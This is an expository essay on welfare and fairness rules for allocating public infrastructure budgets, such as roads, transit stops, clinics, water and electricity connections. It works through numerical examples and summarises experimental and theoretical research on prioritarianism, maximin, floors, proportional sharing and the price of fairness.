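Such formulas reflect prioritarianism, the philosophical view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian maximises Σg(uᵢ), where g rises ever more slowly as utility increases. Enough gains to better-off people can still outweigh gains to the worse-off. Governments that use income weights apply a similar idea to money.

The prioritarian's formula looks just like that of a utilitarian who thinks the first daily bus does more good than the tenth. The utilitarian is only converting buses into welfare, while the prioritarian also gives extra weight to welfare gains for the worst off. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from a list of funded projects which planner had chosen them.

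Prioritarianism cannot satisfy someone who shares Scanlon's view of the man in the transmitter room, because a large enough audience would still outweigh his pain. It also has less public support than one might expect. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) review questionnaires and laboratory experiments and conclude that a large fraction of subjects reject the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. Every power-sum rule with p above 1 satisfies the strict form of this principle.

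Subjects also care a great deal about why people are badly off, and accept differences due to effort more readily than differences due to luck. A power-sum rule does not make this distinction, so it gives the same weight to a villager who moved to the village for the view as to one who was born there and cannot afford to leave. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that a democratic government can hardly put a theory of justice into practice without enough public support, though they do not think that majority support makes a principle right.

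### Nash welfare

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of everyone's utilities. The planner chooses the option with the largest

u₁(x) × u₂(x) × … × uₙ(x).

Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so equal percentage gains count equally. If utility is accessibility, raising one villager from 100 jobs within reach to 110 counts as much as raising one city resident from 100,000 to 110,000. Changing the units of one person's utility multiplies every option's product by the same number, which does not change their ranking, so the planner does not need to know how one person's units compare with another's.

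The product of utilities, or Nash welfare, has attractive properties when the planner can choose a lottery over the options. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard result that the lottery with the highest Nash welfare gives everyone some utility and lies in the "core", which means that no group could do better with a share of influence equal to its share of the population. For instance, no other lottery would give every member of a group making up a quarter of the residents more than four times the utility they get from this one.

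That guarantee does not apply to projects that a planner must build whole or not at all, but maximizing the product still protects people from getting nothing. In the $7 million example, funding A and B leaves 1,000 residents with a utility of 0, so the product is 0. Funding A, C and D gives everyone a utility of 1, so the product is 1.

When utilities are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole product zero. If no affordable plan serves every hamlet, every plan's product is zero and the planner cannot rank them, much as under maximin. Negative utilities are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number. The planner therefore has to measure utility from a zero point that everyone exceeds, and the choice of that point can determine which plan is selected.

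If utility in the hospital example is the number of minutes by which a journey is shorter than two hours, project A raises the sum of logarithms by 266, B by 226 and C by 69, so the planner chooses the city road. If the planner measures from 90 minutes instead, the villagers start with zero utility, and only C makes the product of utilities positive.

Minimising the product of journey times would still favour people who are already close, because cutting a two-minute walk to one minute would count as much as cutting a 90-minute journey to 45.

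Cookson and colleagues examine decisions in which every option is a burden, such as where to put a landfill or a highway, and find that the results for benefits do not hold. Even the core is hard to apply. A group can imagine spending its share of a parks budget by itself, but wherever it puts a landfill, people outside the group may have to live next to it.

### Weights by rank

The generalised Gini index gives people weights according to their position. The planner sorts utilities from the lowest, u₍₁₎, to the highest, u₍ₙ₎, and maximises

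w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎,

where no weight is larger than the one before it. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the first person gives maximin.

One standard choice of weights is the odd numbers, with 1 for the best-off person, 3 for the next and so on. The weighted sum, divided by n², is then average utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. In the hospital example, the average weight is 19,900 for the villagers, 18,900 for the suburb and 9,000 for the city. Multiplying these by the person-minutes saved gives 243 million for A, 340 million for B and 60 million for C, so the rule selects the suburb's road.

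These weights are mild, since a villager's minute counts only slightly more than twice as much as a city resident's. It would count no more if the village were ten hours away, because the index weights people by rank, regardless of how large the gaps between them are.

People whom neither project affects can also change which project wins. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from the worst-off village to the best-off, and a planner can raise one village's utility from 10 to 13 or another's from 20 to 25. If a third village has 40, the second project wins by 120 to 119. If the third village has 15, the first project wins by 89 to 85. This violates the separability condition, though a defender of the rule could reply that ranking below many others is part of being badly off.

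A simpler relative is a weighted mix of the average and the minimum,

(1 − s) × average utility + s × lowest utility,

where s lies between 0 and 1. Using the average rather than the total prevents the minimum from fading into insignificance as the population grows. Applied to journey times, the mix compares an average of 20.7 minutes and a maximum of 90 under A with 23.1 and 60 under C. The planner switches from A to C once s exceeds about 7 per cent.

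Project B does not win at any value of s, because its longest journey is the same as A's and its average is longer. The mix therefore switches from favouring the largest group to favouring the worst-off one, without ever favouring the 900 people in the suburb. A planner who wants a compromise that also helps people second or third from the bottom would do better with the power-sum rule or a full set of rank weights.

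### Lorenz dominance

It is also possible to put off the choice of weights and start by discarding options that are clearly unfair. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, do this in a computer program that plans transport lines for several groups of residents. They sort each option's utilities from lowest to highest and compute the running totals

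L = (u₍₁₎, u₍₁₎ + u₍₂₎, …, u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₙ₎).

One option Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is smaller and at least one is larger. For example, counting from the smaller value, (5, 3) has running totals of 3 and 8, while (8, 0) has 0 and 8, so (5, 3) dominates. A dominated option is worse under every power-sum rule with p above 1 and every generalised Gini index with positive, strictly falling weights, so people who disagree about the right exponent can still agree to discard it.

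With journey times, the planner starts from the longest journey and looks for smaller totals. The last row of the table shows a cheaper road that would save each city resident only two minutes.

| Option | Total minutes, 100 worst-off | Total minutes, 1,000 worst-off | Total minutes, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 9,000 | 54,000 | 234,000 |
| A | 9,000 | 54,000 | 207,000 |
| B | 9,000 | 36,000 | 216,000 |
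| C | 6,000 | 51,000 | 231,000 |
| Cheaper city road | 9,000 | 54,000 | 216,000 |

Lorenz dominance rules out the cheaper city road, because B leaves the same overall total and does more for the worst-off thousand. It also rules out building nothing, which all three original projects dominate. But it doesn't settle the hardest part of the decision, choosing among those three, because each has the smallest total in one column and so none dominates another.

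Michailidis and colleagues see this as an advantage, since decision-makers rarely know their exact preferences before they have seen the options. They add a parameter, λ, that sets how strict the test is. At λ = 0 it is ordinary Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted utilities, so it drops (1, 3) in favour of (4, 2), which has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum. It keeps both (8, 0) and (5, 3). Values in between keep more options than λ = 0 and fewer than λ = 1.

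### A floor under everyone

A floor rule divides the problem in two. The planner first makes sure that everyone has a minimum level of service, f, and then maximises the total:

maximise Σuᵢ(x), subject to uᵢ(x) ≥ f for every person i.

With a floor of 60 minutes in the hospital example, the planner must choose C, because only C brings the village within the limit. With a floor of 90 minutes, every project complies, so the planner chooses A, which saves the most time in total. The rule is as insensitive as maximin to how many people benefit while anyone is below the floor, and becomes purely utilitarian once everyone is above it.

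The formula gives no answer if the budget cannot bring everyone up to the minimum. It is then better to reduce the total number of minutes by which journeys exceed the limit than to reduce the number of people below the minimum, which draws money towards those who have almost reached it. If the limit were 49 minutes, for example, taking one minute off the suburb's journey would bring 900 people within it, so a count of people would favour the suburb over a village road that saved half an hour but left everyone there above the limit. Measured by total excess minutes, the village road would save 3,000 person-minutes and the suburban improvement 900.

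### What groups choose behind a simulated veil

The best-known evidence in favour of floors comes from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992). They studied which principle people would choose if they did not know their own position, as Rawls and Harsanyi imagined. Groups of five students read about four principles for distributing income and practised on sample distributions. According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), the five income classes contained 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent of the population. The averages below assume that these are listed from richest to poorest.

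| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income | A principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,750 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $19,150 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $19,850 | Highest average with a floor of $13,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,050 | Highest floor (maximin) |

In the basic version, each student first made several choices alone and drew a slip of paper that assigned them to an income class. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. A unanimous choice determined which distributions the experimenters could use to pay the students. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

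Frohlich and Oppenheimer report on 98 experiments at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average without a constraint, and only one chose maximin. The floor was the most popular choice at all four universities, including in communist Poland and in the United States under Ronald Reagan.

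Groups rarely had difficulty reaching agreement. Only seven failed to reach a required unanimous decision, all of them in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes.

The students did not want anyone to starve, but they worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work, and several hoped to be rich themselves. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who argued that Rawls's case for maximin is really a case for insurance. A homeowner insures against fire because losing the house would be a calamity, but would not give up every other advantage to make the worst outcome slightly better. This is a reason for a transport authority to guarantee a way of reaching a hospital without spending the rest of its budget on shortening the longest journey.

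### Later experiments

Other researchers have confirmed that maximin is unpopular, but they have not always found that people prefer a floor. Wolf and Lenger (2013), in *Choosing Inequality*, made students' incomes depend largely on what they "inherited" and only partly on their work. Participants accepted stark inequality as long as there was a generous minimum income. *Decisions behind the veil* also let participants choose fair equality of opportunity, and found wide support for both that principle and utilitarianism, with utilitarianism taking precedence.

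The small stakes may explain why maximin does so badly. Participants in a laboratory lose little by earning $1.20 instead of $2.40, whereas Rawls was writing about goods that people need to carry out any plan of life. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, tried to raise the stakes. Each participant chose how to divide money between two people without knowing which of the two they would be. The choices ran from 240 units for one and nothing for the other to an equal split of 80 each, and every step towards equality took 20 units from the better-off person and gave the other 10.

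Participants then earned more money by moving sliders on a screen to an exact position. Only those who had received at least 75 units could see the numbers that made this easy. A clear majority chose the equal split. In an earlier experiment with the same divisions but no slider task, 13.7 per cent chose it.

Teng and colleagues read this as support for the difference principle, but it supports a floor equally well. The equal split was the only sensible division that gave both people the 75 units they needed, so someone who cared only about meeting that minimum would have made the same choice.

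It is also unclear how far a planner should rely on laboratory votes. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that a dominant judgement behind the veil is evidence for that judgement, assuming the veil works and its effects are robust. But the students in these experiments still knew their own talents and prospects, and some mentioned them. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they have when deciding for others as a social planner, which is closer to a transport authority's position. The experiments also concerned income, which people can spend as they like. The results are a reason to take floors seriously in transport, but they do not show what the floor should be.

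### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Critics object that a floor gives too much importance to a cutoff that somebody has to choose. The village road is compulsory if the floor is set at 60 minutes, but no project complies if it is set at 59, even though one minute makes no physical difference to a patient. A planner with a 60-minute floor would also spend the whole budget, if necessary, to bring one hamlet from 61 minutes to 60 before spending anything to bring 9,000 people from 59 to 40.

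Rawls had a related complaint in *A Theory of Justice*, that the rule does not specify how high the minimum should be. He suspected that people who adjust the minimum to suit a society's means may be applying the difference principle without realising it.

The floors chosen in the experiments lend the objection some support. The average floor at each of the three North American universities was between about $10,300 and $11,300, close to the hypothetical $10,000 poverty line that Frohlich and Oppenheimer use for comparison. But individual groups varied by several thousand dollars, and the Polish average was $19,733. People who agree on having a floor may still disagree about its height by a factor of two.

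A defender of floors can reply that an imprecise boundary still has clear cases on either side. Ten minutes to emergency care is enough and four hours is not, even if nobody can say exactly when a journey becomes too long. Some thresholds, such as the amount of water a household needs to stay healthy, also have a basis outside the planner's judgement.

The rival rules also contain arbitrary numbers. Most citizens could debate whether an hour is too far from a hospital, but few could say whether p should be 2 or 4, even though that choice decides whether the suburb or the village gets the road.

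This reply is a convincing defence of having some floor, but it does not remove the sudden jump at the line. A planner can remove the jump by counting the size of each shortfall. At a limit of 59 minutes, project C would leave each villager only one minute over, and a planner who minimised the total excess would still choose it. However, this rule no longer guarantees the minimum, since many small shortfalls could outweigh one person's large one.

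### Proportional sharing

The rules so far all rank options by people's utilities. Proportional sharing instead entitles each of n residents to 1/n of the budget, and a group that wants the same thing can claim its members' combined shares.

Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* that when people share something like a telescope without paying money for it, their reported values are not on a common scale, so adding them up is not a reasonable measure of success. The planner can still check whether any group could use its own share to make all its members better off, because this compares each person only with themselves.

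In participatory budgeting, the method of equal shares turns the idea into a procedure. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes it as a simulation in which voters receive equal parts of the budget and form coalitions to buy projects. A project drops out if its supporters together cannot afford it. In each round, by the formula in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025), the method buys the project x with the smallest ρ that satisfies

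Σⱼ min(ρ·u(x, j), bⱼ) = c(x),

where c(x) is the cost, bⱼ is the money voter j has left, and u(x, j) is 1 for supporters and 0 for everyone else. Supporters therefore pay equal amounts, except that anyone who runs short pays whatever they have left.

In the $7 million example, each of the 3,000 residents receives a notional share of about $2,333. The 2,000 people who like A can buy it for $1,500 each, which leaves them too little for B. The 500 supporters of C have $1.17 million between them and cannot afford its $2 million cost, and neither can the supporters of D afford theirs. The method stops after spending $3 million, and the city needs another rule for the remaining $4 million. If it raises everyone's share until another project becomes affordable, the next one is B, and the majority gets both its projects, as under the utilitarian rule.

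If C and D cost $1 million each instead, each group of 500 can pay for its project, and the method funds A, C and D, which maximin would also accept. The utilitarian rule would fund A, B and one of C and D. Whether proportional sharing helps a minority therefore depends on how much its needs cost. In the hospital example, the village's share covers a hundredth of the cost of its road, so the villagers would wait a century for it even if the region had the same budget every year and let people save their shares.

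Several towns have used the method. According to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024), the method selected 17 projects in Aarau, Switzerland, ten more than a greedy utilitarian method would have. In the paper's tests on data from earlier elections, it often dropped one of the four most popular projects.

*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of equal shares that relaxes the spending limits within bounds, because strict proportionality can produce inefficient results. A city could also choose Phragmén's rule, in which voters earn notional money at a steady rate and buy a project as soon as its supporters together have enough. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis, 2026) shows that equal shares satisfies stronger formal principles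 than Phragmén's rule, but that the two are equally proportional when measured by how much they guarantee to like-minded groups. The paper's tests on real budgeting data closely match the theory.

### Fair shares of bus stops

*Towards Fair and Efficient Public Transportation* (Bullinger, Elkind and Latifian, 2024) applies proportional sharing to stops along a road. If n travellers share a budget of b stops, any n/b of them are entitled to one stop. A single stop is useless, so the basic test concerns groups of at least 2n/b travellers, who are entitled to two. A placement provides "justified representation" if no such group could give every member a shorter journey by abandoning it and building two stops of its own.

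In their example, a planner places six stops for six travellers and has to leave out one of seven possible locations, which are at 0, 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 15 minutes' walk along the road. Two people travel from 0 to 15. The other four start at 1 and travel to 4, 7, 10 and 13 respectively. The figures in the table are for a bus ten times as fast as walking.

| Location left out | Total travel time (minutes) | Longest journey (minutes) | Justified representation? |
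|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 2.4 | No |
| 13 | 8.2 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 10.4 | 2.3 | Yes |

The utilitarian rule leaves out the stop at 0, so both long-distance travellers have to walk for a minute. They make up a third of the population and are entitled to two of the six stops. With stops at 0 and 15, neither would have to walk. The least disruptive way to respect their claim is to leave out the stop at 13, which inconveniences one person. Maximin leaves out the stop at 1, which makes four people walk and shortens the longest journey by only six seconds.

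Bullinger and colleagues prove that minimising total travel time can conflict with justified representation whenever the bus is faster than walking. They also give a method that spaces stops according to where trips begin and end. This method always provides justified representation if time on the bus is negligible.

Such a guarantee is impossible when travellers and stops can be anywhere, rather than along a single road. *Fair Transit Stop Placement* (Aziz, Gai and colleagues, 2026) shows that sometimes every placement leaves some large enough group with a justified complaint. The paper's algorithm limits the size of these complaints. For any group entitled to two stops, no other pair would cut every member's travel time by a factor of more than about 2.41. No algorithm can guarantee a factor below about 1.37 in every case. The model takes travel times between stops as given, so it suits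 a shuttle on a fixed route better than the design of a whole network.

Aziz and colleagues prefer proportional sharing to maximin because a planner who focuses on one isolated resident may choose stops that are convenient for nobody. Under proportional sharing, though, with six travellers and three stops, a group needs four people to claim a pair of stops. A traveller whose trip resembles no one else's has no claim to any stop, however long the walk.

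## How much is lost, and when the conflict disappears

Any rule that departs from the utilitarian sum gives up some total benefit, and the usual measure of this loss is the price of fairness. The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced it in 2011:

price of fairness = (largest attainable total − total under the fairer rule) / largest attainable total.

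In the hospital example, the city road (project A) saves 27,000 person-minutes, the most the budget can buy. Maximin selects the village road (project C), which saves 3,000. The price of fairness is therefore 24,000/27,000, or 89 per cent.

The loss from the same choice is much smaller as a percentage of total travel time. People in the region spend 207,000 person-minutes travelling to the hospital after A and 231,000 after C, an increase of 11.6 per cent. The difference is 24,000 person-minutes in both calculations, so a percentage means little unless the planner also states the baseline.

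The converse measure is the price of efficiency, which is what the worst-off lose under a rule that pays them less attention. Blanco and Gázquez (2022), in *Fairness in maximal covering location problems*, define it as

price of efficiency = (highest attainable minimum − minimum under the chosen rule) / highest attainable minimum.

The measured loss also depends on the baseline. If utility is the number of minutes by which a journey is shorter than two hours, the villagers have 30 under A and 60 under C, so the utilitarian rule's price of efficiency is 50 per cent. If the baseline is instead the villagers' 90-minute journey under A, they have 0 under A and 30 under C, and the price of efficiency is 100 per cent.

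| Project | Share of attainable time savings lost | Extra total travel time, compared with A | Extra length of longest journey, compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (city) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B (suburb) | 33% | 4.3% | 50% |
| C (village) | 89% | 11.6% | 0% |

Time savings are the better baseline for a budget decision, because most of the 207,000 person-minutes of travel would remain whatever the planner built. The percentage based on total travel time also falls if the planner counts more as travel. Adding a 30-minute hospital wait to everyone's journey lowers it from 11.6 to 4.7 per cent, although the projects save the same amount of time. Still, the percentage of total travel time helps show the scale of the loss. Choosing C instead of A makes the average journey 2.4 minutes longer and each villager's journey 30 minutes shorter.

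### How large the loss can be

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved in 2011 that, under two conditions, maximin among n parties never loses more than

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

of the largest total. This is 11 per cent for two parties, 67 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for a hundred. One condition is that every party would be equally well off if the planner did everything for that party alone. The other is that the set of options is convex, meaning that the planner can mix any two options in any proportion.

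A bus agency that can divide its bus-hours freely between routes meets the second condition. Suppose an express route gives the town of East a utility of 1 and the town of West, which it passes through, ½. A local route gives West 1 and East nothing. Running only the express gives a total utility of 1½. Under maximin, the agency gives two-thirds of the hours to the express and one-third to the local route, so that each town gets ⅔. The total is then 1⅓, or 11 per cent lower.

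The loss can be larger with more parties because one route may serve many of them. Suppose a trunk route serves five of nine districts, and each of the other four needs its own route. If every bus runs on the trunk route, five districts get a utility of 1 and the total is 5. Under maximin, each of the five routes must get a fifth of the hours, so all nine districts get ⅕ and the total is 1.8, a loss of 64 per cent. In general, if k of n districts share the trunk route, there are n − k + 1 routes, and the total under maximin is n/(n − k + 1) instead of k. The ratio of the maximin total to the utilitarian total is smallest when k = (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

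Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of utilities, loses less here. It gives the trunk route five-ninths of the hours and each of the others one-ninth, so the total is about 3.2, a loss of 36 per cent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) reports that with two parties the loss under this rule is at most 6.7 per cent.

Places that differ greatly in size rarely have equal best outcomes. Suppose a planner can divide a budget freely, and the whole budget would bring a city 1,000 units of benefit but any one of nine villages only 1. The version of maximin in the 2011 proof compares each party with its own best outcome, so all ten get a tenth of what they could have had. The total is 100.9 units instead of 1,000, a loss of 90 per cent. If the planner equalises the units themselves, as someone comparing journey times would, the loss is 99.9 per cent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*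 proves that the largest possible loss is highest when, as here, one party can gain a great deal and everyone else very little. It also warns against rescaling everyone's best outcome to 1 when utilities have units of their own, such as money, hours of delay or years of life.

When projects are indivisible, the loss can exceed the limit even if the parties' best outcomes are equal. Suppose a full clinic gives one town a utility of 1 and the other 0, and the only other affordable plan is a first-aid post in each town, worth 0.1 to each. Under maximin, the planner chooses the two posts and loses 80 per cent of the attainable total utility, although the limit for two parties is 11 per cent. If the planner could split the clinic without making it less useful, each town would get ½ and there would be no loss.

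The 89 per cent loss in the hospital example is due to the village's small population, not to lumpiness. Even if the planner could split the money among the three roads, with savings proportional to spending, maximin would require spending all of it on the village road, because the village would still have the longest journey when the money ran out.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extend the analysis to rules between maximising the sum and maximising the minimum. They maximise Σuᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), where α = 0 gives the sum, α close to 1 gives Nash welfare, and a growing α approaches maximin. With n parties, the worst-case share of the largest total that is preserved shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), and the equivalent share of the highest minimum shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α). With 10,000 parties, and ignoring constant factors, α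 = 1 could preserve as little as a hundredth of the total and a ten-thousandth of the minimum. Raising α to 4 would increase the worst-case share of the minimum to a tenth but reduce that of the total to about 1/1,600.

Such figures are too pessimistic to predict how much welfare would be lost on any particular road. Bertsimas and colleagues instead suggest using them to choose α once, as a long-term policy, and keeping it for every later decision. In air traffic control, the case they study, they doubt that competing airlines would accept a balance that changed with each day's data. A transport authority has a similar reason to choose α before it knows which district will benefit.

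### Measured prices

Losses in practice can be much smaller than the limits. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites work that found a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange. It also cites a model of heart transplants in the United States in which Nash welfare had a lower price of fairness than maximin.

Blanco and Gázquez study the maximal covering location problem, in which a planner places a fixed number of public facilities, each with a limited radius, to cover as much demand as possible. In their illustration, three facilities serve 200 randomly placed points. The plan with the largest total covers 65.7 per cent of demand, with the facilities serving 1,723, 2,365 and 2,804 units. A more balanced plan covers 62.58 per cent, with 2,126, 2,162 and 2,278 units served. Total coverage is about 4.7 per cent lower under the balanced plan (the "price of fairness"),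 but the smallest amount served by any facility is 23 per cent higher.

This is fairness between facilities, not between residents. Balanced loads matter to a school authority that wants to avoid having one overcrowded school and two half-empty ones. But the balanced plan leaves an extra 3 per cent of demand beyond the reach of any facility, so a planner concerned about people who are badly served might consider it the less fair of the two plans.

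Blanco and Gázquez also ran 1,344 tests using the locations of residential schools and student hostels in Canada, with randomly generated demand. As expected, maximin had the highest price of fairness and the plain sum had the highest price of efficiency. Between these extremes, reducing coverage did not always increase fairness. When facilities could only be placed at sites on a fixed list, a mix of the average and the minimum did better on both measures than a rule that averaged only the smallest loads. The software could only show that some of the solutions were within 5 per cent of the best, so small differences in price may be errors of calculation.

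In some of the tests, a fairer plan had the same total coverage as the utilitarian one. This happened because several plans tied for the largest total, and the utilitarian rule does not rank tied plans by fairness.

### When the two rules agree

Ties can make the conflict disappear. The rules also agree when the worst-served place has enough people, as the village in the hospital example would if its population were above 900. Network models suggest that budget size and the degree of segregation between groups also matter.

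Economies of scale can also remove the conflict between utilitarian and egalitarian goals. A service has economies of scale if its average cost falls as more people use it. Pipes and cables typically do, because much of the cost comes before the first customer connects. The planner must then decide what to charge. A fee brings in money but keeps poorer households out, so a utility seems to have to choose between making its budget go further and reaching everyone.

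Habib and Tompsett (2026), in *Economies of scale and the equity-efficiency trade-off*, tested this in rural Bangladesh, where they built a piped water system that pumps safe groundwater to a tower and on to household taps. The borehole, pump and tank cost $4,795 regardless of how many households connected. Pipes and taps added about $74 per household.

Before construction, 330 households in two communities stated the most they would pay for a connection. Each household then drew a random price and could connect at that price if it was no higher than the amount stated. Honesty was the best strategy, because understating or overstating the amount could only make a household miss a connection it wanted or commit it to a price it thought too high. Demand fell from 88 per cent of households at $1 to 12 per cent at $20. Revenue would be highest at $9.70, when about a third of households would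 connect.

The public cost per connection at price p is

F/M(p) + c − p,

where F is the fixed cost, M(p) is the number of households that connect and c is the cost of connecting each one. The table applies these figures to a village of 200 households, the most the system can serve, and assumes that all of them connect if it is free.

| Connection fee | Households connected | Cost per connection before fee | Public cost per connection |
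|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 200 | $98 | $98 |
| $1 | 176 | $101 | $100 |
| $9.70 | 68 | $145 | $135 |
| $20 | 24 | $274 | $254 |

The utility's net cost per connection is lowest when it charges households nothing. A $1 fee drives away 12 per cent of households, which raises the fixed cost per connection from $24 to $27, so the fee adds about $3 to the cost of each connection and collects only $1. A planner who wants the most connections for the money and a planner who wants nobody left out would therefore both choose free connections.

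Habib and Tompsett calculate that a positive fee would reduce the cost per connection only if households were willing to pay at least 3.4 times as much. Even if the utility could charge each household the most it would pay, the cost would fall only to $89. The utility would also face complaints, since households in the study worried that it would be unfair for neighbours to pay very different amounts.

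Free provision makes sense where a fixed cost is large and demand drops sharply even at low prices. It may not make sense for the water itself, since running a network does not necessarily become cheaper per household as it grows. Connected households in the study were expected to pay small monthly fees. Habib and Tompsett contrast their result with an Indian programme that delivered clean water to homes and had no obvious economies of scale. High prices could have made that service self-sustaining, but only a few households would have bought it.

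The agreement also depends on counting every connection as an equal benefit. Households would have paid about $9 on average, against a cost of $98, so a planner who measured utility by willingness to pay would not build the system. There are good reasons to distrust that measure here, because willingness to pay partly reflects wealth and most households wrongly believed or simply assumed that their wells were safe. After the researchers reported new test results, take-up at prices up to about $8.40 was 40 per cent among households with no detectable arsenic in their water and 86 per cent among those whose water exceeded Bangladesh's legal limit.

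### Electricity in rural Kenya

Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, found a similar pattern of costs and demand for electricity but reached a less favourable conclusion. Working with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority, they randomly varied the price of a grid connection across 150 communities. Nearly every household accepted a free connection, but 23.7 per cent accepted one at $171, a price the government later adopted, and almost nobody paid the standard $398. At prices between zero and $398, households with better walls and more schooling were more likely to connect, so the fee did exclude poorer people.

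Each project had a fixed cost of about $2,450, and connecting each additional household became slightly cheaper as the lines spread. A project with five connections costs about $1,470 per household by the researchers' formula, and one with 20 costs about $1,060. The average is $739 if the whole community connects. A $171 fee would not make up for the savings lost when most households do not connect, so free connections have the lowest public cost per household in Kenya as well.

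But a low-cost electricity connection may still not be worth buying. Lee and colleagues estimate that connecting a whole community costs $62,618 and is worth $12,421 to its residents, based on what they would pay. Newly connected households used very little power, and about 16 and 32 months after connection, the researchers found no meaningful effects on their assets, health or children's test scores.

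Low demand may partly reflect a lack of cash, since households had only eight weeks to pay. When asked about a hypothetical $171 offer, 57.6 per cent of households said they would accept, but only 27.2 per cent would if they had to pay within six weeks. Even without that deadline, the answers imply an average value of about $447 per household, well below the $739 cost. Benefits that take longer to appear, or that spread to neighbours, could narrow the gap.

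The Kenyan result weakens the case for mass electrification under both rules. A utilitarian would look for a project with larger benefits. Someone who follows maximin has to ask whether a grid connection is what the worst-off households most need, because $739 per household might help them more if spent on clean water or a clinic. Economies of scale can determine how to charge for a service, but the planner still has to decide whether to provide it.

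### Why small places still lose

Both experiments took place where networks are relatively cheap to build. Habib and Tompsett chose communities that had more than 150 households, with homes close enough together for a single pipeline. The Kenyan communities were fairly dense and already had transformers, which the cost estimates leave out. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in cost between their larger and smaller communities, but they think costs could be higher in much sparser parts of the country.

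Suppose a hamlet of 20 households needs the same borehole, pump and tank as the village in Bangladesh. The fixed cost is $240 per household, which brings the cost of each connection to about $314, compared with $98 in a village of 200. The $19,600 needed to connect the village would pay for three such hamlets, or 60 households. Economies of scale therefore help poor people inside a place that gets a network, because they are the cheapest to include, but put people in small places at a disadvantage when the planner decides where to build.

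Whether the two rules disagree about the hamlets depends on how contaminated their wells are compared with the village's. If all the wells are equally contaminated and the budget cannot reach everyone, maximin ranks the village and the hamlets equally. Leximin applied to households selects the village because that leaves fewer households with unsafe water, and the utilitarian rule also selects the village. The rules conflict if the hamlets' wells are worse and the budget can reach all the hamlets, because maximin then puts their 60 households ahead of the village's 200.

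A cheaper technology could reduce the conflict. The $314 figure applies if the hamlet needs a smaller copy of the village's network at the full fixed cost, but a single deep well with a hand pump might provide safe water for much less. The well would not bring water into people's homes, so the planner would have to decide whether safe water within walking distance is enough.

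## What the two rules build in siting and network models

Planners can compare the two rules before building anything by computing the plan that each rule selects for the same region and budget. The simplest models choose where to put clinics, schools and other facilities. The p-median problem applies the utilitarian rule by placing p facilities to minimize the total distance people travel to the nearest one. The p-center problem applies maximin by minimizing the longest distance anyone travels to the nearest facility. Here p is the number of facilities, not the exponent in the power-sum rule.

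*Extended p-median problems for balancing service efficiency and equality* (Kong, Lian and colleagues, 2024) traces the p-median and p-center problems to a 1964 paper by S. L. Hakimi. If wⱼ people live at place j and dⱼ is their distance from the nearest facility, the p-median problem chooses sites that minimise Σwⱼdⱼ, the total distance across all residents. The p-center problem chooses sites that minimise max dⱼ, the longest distance from any place, regardless of how many people live there.

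### Clinics along a road

Suppose four towns lie along a straight road. The town at kilometre 0 has 6,000 people, the one at kilometre 4 has 3,000, the one at kilometre 10 has 900 and the one at kilometre 20 has 100. A health authority can put clinics only in the towns.

| Clinics | Rule | Sites (km) | Average distance (km) | Longest distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p-median | 0 | 2.3 | 20 |
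| 1 | p-center | 10 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 2 | p-median | 0, 4 | 0.7 | 16 |
| 2 | p-center | 4, 20 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 3 | p-median | 0, 4, 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | p-center | 0, 10, 20 | 1.2 | 4 |

With one clinic, the p-median site is the largest town, because more than half the population lives there. Moving the clinic elsewhere along the road would lengthen more journeys than it shortened. The p-center site is halfway between the two ends, and it would be the same even if only one family lived at kilometre 20.

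With two clinics, the p-center solution leaves the largest town without one. The average distance is then 2.9 km, compared with 2.3 km for a single clinic at the p-median site. An authority that followed maximin could therefore pay for twice as many clinics and still increase total travel.

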